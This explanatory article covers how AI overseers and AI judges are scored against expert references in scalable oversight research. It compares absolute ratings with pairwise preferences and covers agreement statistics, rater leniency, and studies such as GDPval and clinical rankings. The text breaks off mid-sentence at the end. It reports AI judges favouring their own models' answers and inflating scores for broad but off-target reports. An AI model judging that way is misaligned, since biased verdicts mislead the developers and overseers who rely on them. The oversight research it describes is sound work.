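# Absolute ratings and pairwise preferences as expert references for scoring AI overseers

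## What an overseer is and why it needs an expert reference

In AI safety research, an overseer is a person, an AI judge or a team of both that assesses an AI system's outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, code or reports. Developers use these assessments to decide what to release, what to send back and, during training, which behaviour to reward. Assessment gets difficult when the system does work that the overseer could not do alone. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system.

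An overseer's verdicts alone don't show whether they are good, because an overseer can give careful reasons and still approve the wrong outputs. So researchers have subject experts judge the same outputs and compare the overseer's verdicts with theirs. The experts' judgments are called the expert reference, and they come in two main forms. An expert can grade each output on a fixed scale (an absolute rating) or say which of two outputs is better (a pairwise preference).

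### An oversight experiment

The standard design is called sandwiching, and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes its three roles. A non-expert wants a task done but can neither do it nor check it without help. A model can do the task but may not do what the non-expert wants. An expert can judge the result reliably but stays out of the work until there is a result. The design is named for the model's position between the two people. Researchers give the non-expert help, often from an AI, and measure how close the non-expert's supervision comes to the expert's.

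Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran a fairly pure test of the overseer's side of this. They hired 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions in contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language that almost nobody speaks. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The freelancers first marked on a slider how likely they thought each option was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, moved the slider again, and searched the web for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, before giving a final verdict. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also got a list of points worth researching, written by GPT-4.

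An expert wrote the Lojban questions from scratch, and domain experts helped adapt the others and verified the answers. Using these verified answers, the researchers found that GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, freelancers with the research list on 73%, and freelancers without it on 74%. The gap between the two groups was small enough to be noise. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers unread would have scored 75%, so up to sixteen hours of research per freelancer gave no improvement over blind acceptance. After their research, both groups were also more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, and without the verified answers this would have looked like a good sign.

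An answer key's reliability depends on the people who wrote it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and newer experiment, in which non-experts picked the true one of two statements about little-known technologies. Reading a debate between two AIs raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. But the researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no domain expert verified them. If a statement they labeled true is false, the judges who correctly rejected it are marked wrong.

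### Where an answer key stops working

Scoring an overseer against an answer key takes little expert time. Recchia and colleagues used 48 verified answers to mark about 5,000 verdicts, and no expert had to look at any of the verdicts. This works because every question has one right option and the overseer's verdict has the same form as the key.

Much of what people now ask AI systems to produce has no answer key. A code review that catches two of three bugs and raises one false alarm is neither right nor wrong, and how good it is depends on how serious the missed bug was. The same is true of summaries and research reports. Long ones are even harder to judge, because every sentence can be sound and the whole can still fail to meet the needs of the person who asked for it.

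*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an AI how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The AI's report ran to several thousand words (about 12,000 tokens) and covered the software's syntax and general background, but spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem. An AI judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. The report contained no single false claim that an answer key could have flagged, and it took human graders to show that the judge had given a high score for broad coverage when the question was barely answered.

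Some tasks lie in between, and researchers can adapt the idea of an answer key to them. Zhou and colleagues had non-experts guide a model in writing a requirements document, which describes what a new website must do. They scored each document by the share of required features it contained. In one comparison, with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the document, their method raised that share from 0.359 to 0.554. A language model played the user in most of these runs, and another did the large-scale scoring. The researchers knew which features to require because they had first built the target document from a real website. But people who ask for a report usually can't say in advance what a perfect one contains.

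An answer key is also not enough when solutions can earn partial credit. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 exam solutions by high-school students and had experts grade them step by step against a reference solution. Although mathematics has right answers, they used these human grades as the reference for scoring four AI judges, which were given the same rubric. Qwen 3.5 Plus, the best of the four, matched the expert's score exactly on 37.9% of the solutions and missed it by two points or more on 26.3%. The judges did better on AI-written solutions to the same problems, where the highest rate of exact matches was 67.6%.

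The hardest cases are questions on which experts themselves disagree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses a human judge who must decide how much an experiment tells us about whether an AI system is scheming, or secretly working towards its own goals. Scalable oversight usually handles a large question by splitting it into smaller ones, but here the smaller questions may still require difficult judgments, with nobody available to write an answer key.

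### Two ways to ask an expert

Suppose the task is to summarise a long drug trial report on one page for hospital nurses. Summary A gets the dose and the results right but omits the side effect that nurses most need to watch for. Summary B lists the side effect but overstates the dose tenfold. An expert reads both and thinks nurses should be given neither, though A is somewhat closer to usable. How much of this judgment the researchers record depends on whether they ask the expert to rate each summary or to choose between them.

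| What the researchers ask for | What this expert answers |
|---|---|
| Absolute rating from 1 to 7, with a description of each level | A: 3, B: 2 |
| Forced choice | A |
| Choice with a tie option | A, or a tie if the gap seems too small to matter |
| Choice with a "both bad" vote | Both bad |
| Strength of preference | A is slightly better |

The expert's opinion is the same in all three formats. A forced choice records which summary is better but not that both are unfit for use, while a "both bad" vote records only that both are unfit. The ratings seem to record both facts, provided that a 3 means the same thing to this expert as to others. Careful projects therefore describe the levels in words, so a 3 might mean "needs correction before anyone relies on it". A coarse scale can also hide a difference. If the expert had given both summaries a 2, the ratings would not show that A was better.

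All of these variants are in use, several of them in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues alone. For one set of research reports, three experts scored each report from 0 to 100 on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. For medical reviews, eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology compared pairs on a five-level scale, from a strong preference for one review, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. The researchers coded the levels from 0 to 4 and averaged them to get a single verdict per pair. A set of creative-writing pairs derives preferences from ratings. Evaluators rated each text from 0 to 3, and the higher-rated text counted as preferred if it led by at least one point and two of three evaluators agreed.

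"Both bad" votes aren't rare either. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots, and found that 17.0% were "both are bad" and another 18.7% were ties. Projects handle "both bad" votes differently. *CoArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents by human comparison, stores them under their own label but counts them as ties in the ranking. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, drops a comparison if even one annotator marks it "Neither response is valid".

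### Reliability and validity

An expert judgment can be unreliable or invalid. Reliability is the extent to which judgments repeat, either between experts (inter-rater) or for one expert over time (intra-rater). Validity is the extent to which a judgment measures the quality that the researchers care about. If every expert on a panel favours the longer report, their judgments will be reliable but will measure length instead. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) states that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

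Validity is harder to check than reliability, and the instructions given to annotators can undermine it. Chen and colleagues had annotators grade 640 long documents on logical structure, presentation and bias, and the annotators' agreement was high. But the instructions did not ask for exhaustive fact-checking, so an overseer that is good at catching false claims would get little credit when scored against those grades, even if the grades are reliable.

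The simplest measure of reliability is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two experts give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but can mislead, because some agreement comes from chance. Artstein gives the example of a search for rare phrases that make up about 1% of a text. Two annotators who each mark a completely different 1% still agree on the 98% of the text that neither marked.

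The amount of agreement expected by chance depends on the question format. Two experts answering at random agree half the time on a forced choice between two options, but only about one time in seven on a seven-point scale. So 70% agreement on forced choices and 49% exact agreement on a seven-point scale, if all grades are used equally often, are both about 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Comparing the raw percentages would make the forced choices seem much more reliable than the ratings.

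Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the disagreement among the experts and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce, given how often they use each verdict. Alpha is 1 when the experts agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. In the paper's worked example, two observers sort ten items into 0s and 1s and agree on six of them, or 60%. But 14 of their 20 verdicts are 0s, so they would often agree by chance, and alpha is only 0.095.

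Alpha works with any number of experts and with missing data. It can also account for the size of a disagreement, which makes it suitable for ratings. With the usual squared distances, a disagreement between 6 and 7 counts as 1, and one between 1 and 7 counts as 36. The choice of distance changes the result. For one small dataset, Krippendorff computes an alpha of 0.743 when treating the numbers as labels and 0.849 when treating them as points on a scale. Researchers commonly consider values above 0.8 reliable, though many accept somewhat lower values.

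Alpha can be high for a whole dataset but low for the part that matters. In a study that Artstein describes, four people rated the coherence of a conversational character's replies from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 for the direct replies, but only 0.097 for the evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. The raters could tell that evasive replies were generally worse than direct ones, but not which evasive replies were better than others. Those ratings are therefore too noisy to test whether an overseer can pick the better of two evasive replies.

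The expert reference is itself a measurement with error. When a second evaluator regraded 50 of the student solutions for Mao and colleagues, the two scores matched exactly on 82% and never differed by two points or more. This is close to the best agreement one can expect, since the rubric was detailed and the subject has right answers. For the research reports scored from 0 to 100, Chen and colleagues cite 68.44% agreement among the experts.

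This error affects the overseer's score. If the experts' forced choices are wrong on 10% of the pairs, an overseer that is always right scores 90%, and the experts' mistakes can be mistaken for its own. A worse overseer can score higher if it makes the same mistakes as the experts.

Absolute ratings and pairwise preferences are open to different errors, so the same overseer may look good against one and mediocre against the other. The choice between them also depends on what the overseer is for. A hospital that wants to stop dangerous summaries needs to know whether an overseer can recognise one without another to compare it with, but a developer who wants the better of two drafts for training doesn't need to know this. Which form of expert judgment measures an overseer's quality more accurately, and for which use?

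## How an overseer is scored against each kind of reference

When the reference consists of absolute ratings, the experts and the overseer grade the same outputs on the same scale. If several experts graded an output, researchers usually average their grades. The overseer's mean error is the average distance between its grade and the experts' grade, measured in points on the scale. Some researchers use the mean squared error instead, which squares each distance before averaging so that large misses count for more. Krippendorff's alpha usually squares the distances too.

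How good an overseer looks can depend on the measure. Mao and colleagues tested AI judges on students' mathematics solutions and reported both exact matches and squared error. GPT-5.2 matched the expert's score on 33.9% of the solutions, only four percentage points behind the best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus. But its mean squared error was 5.28, about twice Qwen's 2.67, because it made larger errors. It was off by five points or more on 7.6% of the solutions, compared with 1.8% for Qwen. For two human graders, the mean squared error was 0.18.

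None of these numbers measures whether the overseer is too generous or too strict, which matters greatly if its job is to stop bad work. Mao and colleagues looked into this for Gemini 3 Pro by reviewing the 64 solutions on which its score differed from the expert's by two points or more. In the largest group, 26 solutions, the disagreement was over how severe the errors were, and Gemini often gave partial credit that the rubric did not allow. In another 20, the human graders penalised gaps in the logic more heavily than Gemini did.

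Turning the grades into decisions tests a gatekeeper more directly. Researchers set an acceptance threshold and count every grade at or above it as an acceptance, for both the experts and the overseer. The overseer can then err by accepting an output that the experts reject or by rejecting one that they accept. It's best to report these two errors separately, since they are rarely equally harmful.

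In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with images and software tools, three annotators gave pass/fail verdicts from the start. They judged 100 agent runs, and by majority they passed 44 and failed 56. An AI judge wrongly passed 2 of the 56 failed runs and wrongly failed 12 of the 44 good ones. It agreed with the majority verdict on 86% of runs, but that figure doesn't show that most of its mistakes were good runs it failed. A developer could trust this judge's passes, since 32 out of 34 were right, but would lose more than a quarter of the good runs.

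### Scoring against preferences

When the reference is a set of pairwise preferences, researchers score the overseer on pairs of outputs for the same task. The overseer either chooses between the two outputs or grades them separately, in which case the output with the higher grade counts as its choice. Its score is the share of pairs on which it picks the output the expert preferred. Researchers also need a rule for scoring ties.

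When the reference is a pairwise preference, only the order of the overseer's grades counts. If the expert prefers A to B, an overseer that grades them 7 and 6 scores the same as one that grades them 2 and 1. Ratings can also be converted into pairwise preferences, as with the creative-writing pairs described earlier. Three rated outputs with different grades give three pairs, and four give six. Preferences can't be converted back into ratings, because we can't work out from any number of "A is better" verdicts that A deserves a 6.

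### Two overseers in opposite order

Suppose experts rate three outputs for each of two tasks on a scale from 1 to 7, and an output needs at least a 4 to be used. Two overseers, X and Y, grade the same six outputs.

| Output | Experts | Overseer X | Overseer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, A | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Task 1, B | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Task 1, C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Task 2, D | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Task 2, E | 2 | 5 | 3 |
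| Task 2, F | 1 | 4 | 1 |

When scored against the experts' pairwise preferences, X gets all six within-task pairs right. Y gets only four right, because it swaps A and B, and also D and E.

The result reverses when X and Y are scored against ratings. X matches the experts exactly on task 1 but is three points too high on every output of task 2, for a mean error of 9/6, or 1.5. Y is off by one point on four outputs, for a mean error of 4/6, or about 0.67. X accepts three of the four outputs the experts consider unacceptable (C, D, E and F), and Y accepts none.

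| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Within-task pairs in the experts' order | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mean error in points | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Unacceptable outputs accepted | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

X grades each output relative to the others for the same task, so the best one gets a high grade even when all of them are poor. X adds the same three points to D, E and F, so the extra points cancel out in every comparison between them. Y rates the quality of the work roughly correctly but can't separate outputs that are close in quality.

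X is better at picking the best output for each task, since it picks the ones the experts rated 6 and 3, while Y picks the ones they rated 5 and 2. But Y is better at deciding which outputs may be used. It would make no mistakes, while X would let through everything on task 2.

Comparisons across tasks would reveal the problem with X, but more of the usual comparisons within a task would not. The experts gave the two items different ratings in eight cross-task pairs, and X orders only three of these pairs correctly, while Y orders seven correctly. However, researchers rarely collect such comparisons, and it is hard to say whether a summary of a drug trial is better than a code review. Rescaling X's grades wouldn't fix the problem, because X gives a 6 to both A and D, which the experts rated 6 and 3. Any rescaling would still give A and D equal grades.

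*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports a real case similar to overseer X. A cheap AI judge scored answers to 4,961 prompts from five chatbot set-ups, one of them deliberately unhelpful. The reference was a stronger model, GPT-5, rather than human experts. The judge's raw average scores put 90.9% of the pairs of set-ups in the same order as the reference. But the raw scores were no use for estimating how good each set-up was, because the 95% confidence intervals computed from them never contained the reference's average in 50 repetitions.

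### Good scores overall, poor choices

Researchers can easily miss Overseer Y's weakness if they summarise its grades with a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of grades rise and fall in step and 0 if they are unrelated. Across all six outputs, Y's grades correlate with the experts' at 0.88 and X's at 0.49. Researchers can measure how well an overseer separates outputs for the same task by subtracting each task's average from the grades before computing the correlation. Y's correlation then drops to 0.70, and X's rises to 1.

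Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this gap on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. An AI judge scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt counted as its choice. Developers use this procedure, called best-of-N selection, to get a better answer from a model by sampling several. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, which many teams would accept, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

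To measure what the judge's choices were worth, Landesberg calculated

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

where each quality is an average reference score. Recovery is 0% if the judge does no better than chance and 100% if it always finds the best answer. This judge's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, when a random pick among four would succeed about a quarter of the time.

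The overall correlation was higher mainly because some prompts get better answers than others from every model. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's scores. A judge can get a respectable correlation by recognising these prompts, but this doesn't help it choose among four answers to one prompt.

Ties made the choices worse. The judge used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt got identical scores. Landesberg gives an example with four answers whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge scores them all the same, the choice is random, and the expected quality is about 0.74 instead of 0.90.

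The outputs in the test also strongly affect the result. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers, the same judge's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. He recommends testing judges on answers as similar as those they will have to choose between. That is good advice for best-of-N selection, but an overseer that has to reject bad work should also be tested on some.

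Landesberg took the reference scores behind these numbers from the earlier project, and according to Landesberg and Narayan, those scores came from GPT-5. The later paper also names GPT-5 as the judge, whereas the earlier one names GPT-4.1-nano. The study is therefore good evidence that an overall correlation can hide poor choices, but weaker evidence of how well any particular judge would do against human experts.

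On 7,000 pairs, the judge chose better when it compared the answers directly than when it scored each one separately. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though 500 of the pairs were easy ones with a deliberately bad answer. But in a stricter test, with four answers per prompt and all six pairs compared, comparisons did worse than single scores. Recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with single scores for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6% and 79.8% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. These samples are small, and fewer ties don't guarantee better choices, because the comparisons must also be accurate. How an overseer gives its verdicts is a separate decision from how the experts give theirs.

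### What noisy experts do to the score

So far we have assumed that the experts in the X and Y example are right. Real experts disagree, and *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, gives an idea of how much their disagreement matters.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task is to make a document, spreadsheet or slide deck, which takes a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect, because models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

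Because these comparisons are expensive, the researchers also built an automated grader on GPT-5 and checked its verdicts against the experts'. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. But 71% isn't necessarily the highest score a grader could reach, so this one may be more than five points below the limit.

That reading is wrong under simple assumptions. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and each expert finds the right answer with the same probability $p$, independently of the other. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

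$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.82$. An overseer that is always right would therefore score 82%.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of the grader's accuracy, $q$. The grader and an expert agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.66$, and $q$ is about 0.75. On these assumptions, an expert is right a little more than 80% of the time, about eight points more often than the grader. This gap is somewhat larger than the five-point gap in agreement because noise in the reference moves every overseer's score towards 50%.

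The calculation is only an illustration, and its result depends heavily on the assumption of equal difficulty. Suppose instead that 42% of the pairs are so clear that all experts agree, and that the experts choose at random on the other 58%. Two experts would again agree on 71% of the pairs (42% plus half of 58%), but now no overseer could expect to score above 71%, because nobody can predict a random choice. If the truth lies somewhere between these two cases, so does the limit. Mistakes that the experts share would also distort the estimate, because they raise agreement without raising accuracy.

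In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues code a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the human's work as 0 and a tie as 0.5. Agreement on a comparison is $1 - |H - A|$, where $H$ is the expert's verdict and $A$ the grader's, so a tie against a win counts as half an agreement. A grader that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%. The exact averages by this formula are 65.7% and 70.8%. They exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not handle reliably.

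The averages also hide differences between models. The grader agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and the researchers point to evidence that models favour their own answers. Experts also agreed with each other most about the weaker models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. Agreement measured on one set of outputs may therefore be a poor guide to agreement on another.

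Using several experts per comparison makes the reference less noisy. If three experts are each right 82% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 91% of the time, so a perfect overseer would score about 91% instead of 82%. *GDPval* had three people grade each sample of a model's work, but its agreement figures compare individual verdicts rather than majority verdicts.

Absolute ratings have the same problem, and again an overseer can match the reference more often than individual people match each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators independently labelled 168 images. Two annotators gave the same label 57.6% of the time on average, while an AI judge matched the majority label of all four 67.9% of the time. Part of this gap arises because a majority label is less erratic than one person's label. But the judge still did better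 in a more even comparison, where its scores correlated at 0.698 with the average of the four annotators, while each annotator's scores correlated at between 0.587 and 0.657 with the average of the other three.

Some studies estimate an upper bound on an AI judge's score from how well individual people agree with the group. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), which tested AI judges on 20 language tasks, drew individual answers at random, measured how well they matched the combined answers of all annotators, and averaged the results over 1,000 draws. The paper warns that a model may exceed this estimate. This can happen because the estimate describes a typical annotator, and an AI judge can be more consistent than that.

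### Ranking systems against clinical specialists

Researchers often want to know which AI system is best, rather than which of two answers is better. In that case, they can score an overseer by how it ranks the systems. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, did this with 149 American physicians. The questions came from doctors using OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical AI tool. Within their own specialty, the physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, without knowing which system had written which. They judged each pair on accuracy, clinical usefulness and three other qualities, using a five-step scale from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better".

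GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude then judged the same pairs as the physicians. For each judge, the researchers ranked the systems by wins minus losses and compared that ranking with the physicians' using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Gemini averaged 0.47, Claude 0.27 and GPT-5.5 −0.20. A jury combining all three averaged −0.07, lower than Gemini or Claude alone.

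With only four systems, each ranking contains six pairs, so these numbers rest on just thirty pairs across the five qualities. If there were no ties, Gemini ordered 22 of the thirty as the physicians did, Claude 19 and GPT-5.5 12. Moving one system from last place to first lowers tau from 1 to 0. A shift like this may explain much of GPT-5.5's result, since the physicians ranked it last on all five qualities and it strongly favoured its own answers, above all on accuracy and clinical usefulness. The AI judges and the physicians generally agreed that OpenEvidence was the best system.

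The reference ranking is also uncertain in places. In the physicians' comparisons on accuracy, wins minus losses was −1.5% for Claude and −2.1% for Gemini, each with a margin of error of about eight points. A judge that ranked Gemini above Claude would be marked wrong on that pair, even though the physicians hardly distinguished between the two.

Feng and colleagues report that physicians agreed with each other 74% to 77% of the time, compared with 71% in *GDPval*, but the researchers counted two verdicts as agreeing if they were at most one step apart on a five-step scale. "About equal" therefore agrees with both "A is somewhat better" and "B is somewhat better", and two people choosing steps at random would agree 52% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and only 0.09 for how easy an answer is to verify. The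 physicians spent a median of about two minutes on each submission. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the participants, although none of the researchers was affiliated with the company and the statistician analyzed the results without knowing which system was which.

### Formats in earlier oversight experiments

Two older OpenAI studies of AI-written critiques, which point out flaws in a piece of work, show how researchers came to use both absolute ratings and pairwise preferences. People graded the critiques in both studies, so the results measure how well an overseer finds problems more than how good its final verdicts are.

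*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) mainly used absolute judgments. Labelers marked AI-written critiques of summaries as helpful or not. In a separate experiment, labelers searched summaries for flaws, either alone or with the help of eight AI-written critiques. They gave each flaw a severity level and each summary a rating from 1 to 7. On AI-written summaries, unassisted labelers found flaws in 54% and gave an average rating of 5.6, while assisted labelers found flaws in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

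The lower rating alone isn't evidence of better oversight, because the critiques might have persuaded people to complain about good summaries. To check, the researchers tested labelers on other summaries with known flaws, which writers had planted to be hard to spot. The writers later judged whether the labelers had found them. Labelers found the planted flaws 27% of the time without help and 45% with it, and the share of valid critiques barely changed (73% and 71%).

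Saunders and colleagues first tried comparisons, using the combined verdicts of five unassisted people as the reference. Human-written critiques made a single person's comparisons significantly more accurate. The improvement from AI-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise, and they dropped the set-up because it needed much more labeling to show an effect.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) combined the two formats. Contractors saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several features, including how many serious problems it covered and how helpful it was overall. The researchers then kept only the order of the ratings, because people's ratings are more consistent within one comparison than across many. A critique rated 2 therefore beat one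 rated 1, and ties counted as half a win.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* had contractors rate critiques that other reviewers wrote with help from CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs. It reports that a second person preferred the assisted reviewers' critiques to those of unassisted reviewers more than 60% of the time. McAleese and colleagues caution that preferences partly reflect style and can make a model look better than it is, so they also had contractors plant bugs in the code and measured how often a critique caught them. Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT caught about as many of these bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and they reported fewer bugs that did not exist.

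## How experts grade single outputs and why their standards differ

An expert who grades a single summary compares it with a standard she remembers rather than with another summary. That standard comes from her instructions and the summaries she has read before. She then picks the rating that seems to fit. Two experts can disagree because one has a higher standard in mind, or they may think equally well of the summary and still disagree on whether to call it a 4 or a 5.

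A simple model captures much of this:

$$\text{rating} = \text{leniency} + \text{stretch} \times \text{quality} + \text{noise}$$

Leniency raises or lowers all of an expert's grades by the same amount. Stretch is the number of points she adds for each extra unit of quality, so an expert with little stretch gives almost everything a similar grade. Noise is the remaining variation in her grades, whether from a misread sentence or an opinion that nobody else shares.

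Suppose two experts, Hana and Leo, grade four outputs from 1 to 7. Hana has a leniency of −1 and a stretch of 1, while Leo has a leniency of 3 and a stretch of 0.5. For now, their grades have no noise.

| Output | Quality | Hana | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Hana and Leo rank the outputs in the same order, so they would give the same answer to all six forced choices. But their grades match only on D and differ by 1.5 points on average. Krippendorff's alpha with squared distances is 0.58. If an output needs at least a 4 to be used, Hana rejects A and B while Leo accepts everything. An overseer with Hana's standards would look far too strict when scored against Leo's grades.

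Medical educators call this the hawk-dove effect, after strict and lenient examiners. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, studied 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave in a British clinical examination for physicians. Two examiners marked each candidate on each task, so the candidate couldn't be the cause of a consistent gap between their marks. According to *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, the effect accounted for 12% of the variation in that examination. In a test of communication skills, it accounted for 44%, while differences in the students' ability accounted for 10.3%.

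Professional translators differ too, even when they have the same training and mark specific errors instead of giving an overall impression. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), each rater got about the same amount of work, with the same number of passages from each translation system. The raters' average scores still varied by up to 20% around the mean for English to German and up to 30% for Chinese to English.

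### Standardizing each expert's grades

If two reviewers each grade one paper, and the papers are different, nobody can tell a lenient reviewer from a good paper. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) starts from this problem and allows for reviewers whose scales are distorted in any way at all, not only by leniency and stretch. With many grades per expert, researchers often make the simpler assumption and standardize. They subtract the expert's average grade from each of her grades and divide by her standard deviation, which measures how widely her grades spread:

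$$z = \frac{\text{rating} - \text{expert's mean}}{\text{expert's standard deviation}}$$

Hana's mean is 4 and her standard deviation 2.24. Leo's are 5.5 and 1.12. After standardizing, both experts have the same four scores: −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The disagreement is gone because leniency and stretch cancel. If we put the model into the formula and leave out the noise, we get

$$z = \frac{\text{quality} - \text{mean quality of the batch}}{\text{standard deviation of quality in the batch}}$$

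Standardizing works for Hana and Leo because they graded the same four outputs. Suppose two experts with identical standards grade different batches, one from a weak model and one from a strong model. The first expert gives 1, 2 and 3, and the second gives 5, 6 and 7. Standardizing turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The weak model's best output, a 3, now ranks above the strong model's worst, a 5, and the two models look equally good. Standardizing also removes the acceptance bar, because a score of 0 means "average for this expert's batch" and an average output may be excellent or useless.

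Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, showed that a system's ranking can depend on which other translations were rated alongside its own. WMT is an annual machine translation conference that ranks systems by standardized human ratings. Knowles removed the human translations from the data, standardized the remaining ratings again and recalculated the rankings. If standardizing corrected only for differences between annotators, the remaining systems should have kept their order. The order changed for 4 of 21 language pairs when annotators had rated separate sentences, with nearly every system in each batch. It changed for 18 of 25 when they had rated the sentences of whole documents, so that a batch could hold only some of the systems. Many of the changes were small, such as two close systems swapping places.

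Standardizing ratings is therefore safer when every expert sees a similar mix of outputs. In *ELQA* (2022), a study of answers to questions about English, raters graded five answers to each question, one from each of the five sources being compared, so no rater's average could fall just because she had seen more answers from a weak source.

Another remedy is to have every expert grade the same set of outputs, then use each expert's mean and standard deviation on that set to standardize the rest of her grades. Because the outputs are the same, differences in how they are graded must come from the experts. Knowles and Lo (2024) recommend this in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, after studying such sets from WMT 2022. Each set had about 100 sentences, which is little extra work for someone who rates 5,000 more but a third of the total for someone who rates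 200 more.

Experts may also adjust to a batch on their own. Listeners who rate synthetic speech tend to use the whole scale, whether the samples range from terrible to excellent or only from good to excellent. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) studied this by repeating a listening test with fewer and fewer systems, all from the better end of the range. An expert who does this changes her leniency and stretch to suit the batch, so even her raw grades don't show how good the batch was.

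### Coarse steps and crowding at the top

Real rating scales have discrete steps and a maximum, which the simple model leaves out. Hana would give an output of quality 10 a grade of 9, but her scale stops at 7, so it gets the same grade as D. As AI systems improve, more of their outputs get the top grade, and an overseer that can tell good work from excellent work gets no credit for it.

Annotators in Knowles and Lo's data used the same scale differently. Seventeen of them rated the same sentences translated from English to Japanese, in the same order, on a slider from 0 to 100. One never gave a rating below 52. Another gave 53 of their 100 ratings between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, and 14 between 31 and 34. If we treat each cluster as a single grade, 39% of all pairs of that annotator's ratings are ties, mostly in the top cluster.

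The clusters lay close to tick marks on the slider. In earlier years the slider had ticks at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and the grades of annotators who used only a few values clustered around those instead. So for some annotators, a scale with 101 values may have only five or seven. When such an annotator changes her mind about a sentence, the grade can jump by 17 or even 33 points.

Standardizing can't fix this, because it shifts and rescales an annotator's grades without changing the shape of their distribution. It can even do harm by magnifying small differences. One annotator's 100 ratings all fell between 83 and 87, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Standardizing turns a one-point difference between two of those ratings, perhaps six pixels on the screen, into 1.3 standard deviations. An annotator whose grades have a standard deviation of 25 would have to rate two outputs more than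 30 points apart to produce the same gap. Dividing by the standard deviation assumes that an expert's grades vary because the outputs do, but when the grades barely vary, much of the variation may be noise.

Some researchers fit a model that has the steps built in. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this for summaries that raters grade from 1 to 5 on several dimensions:

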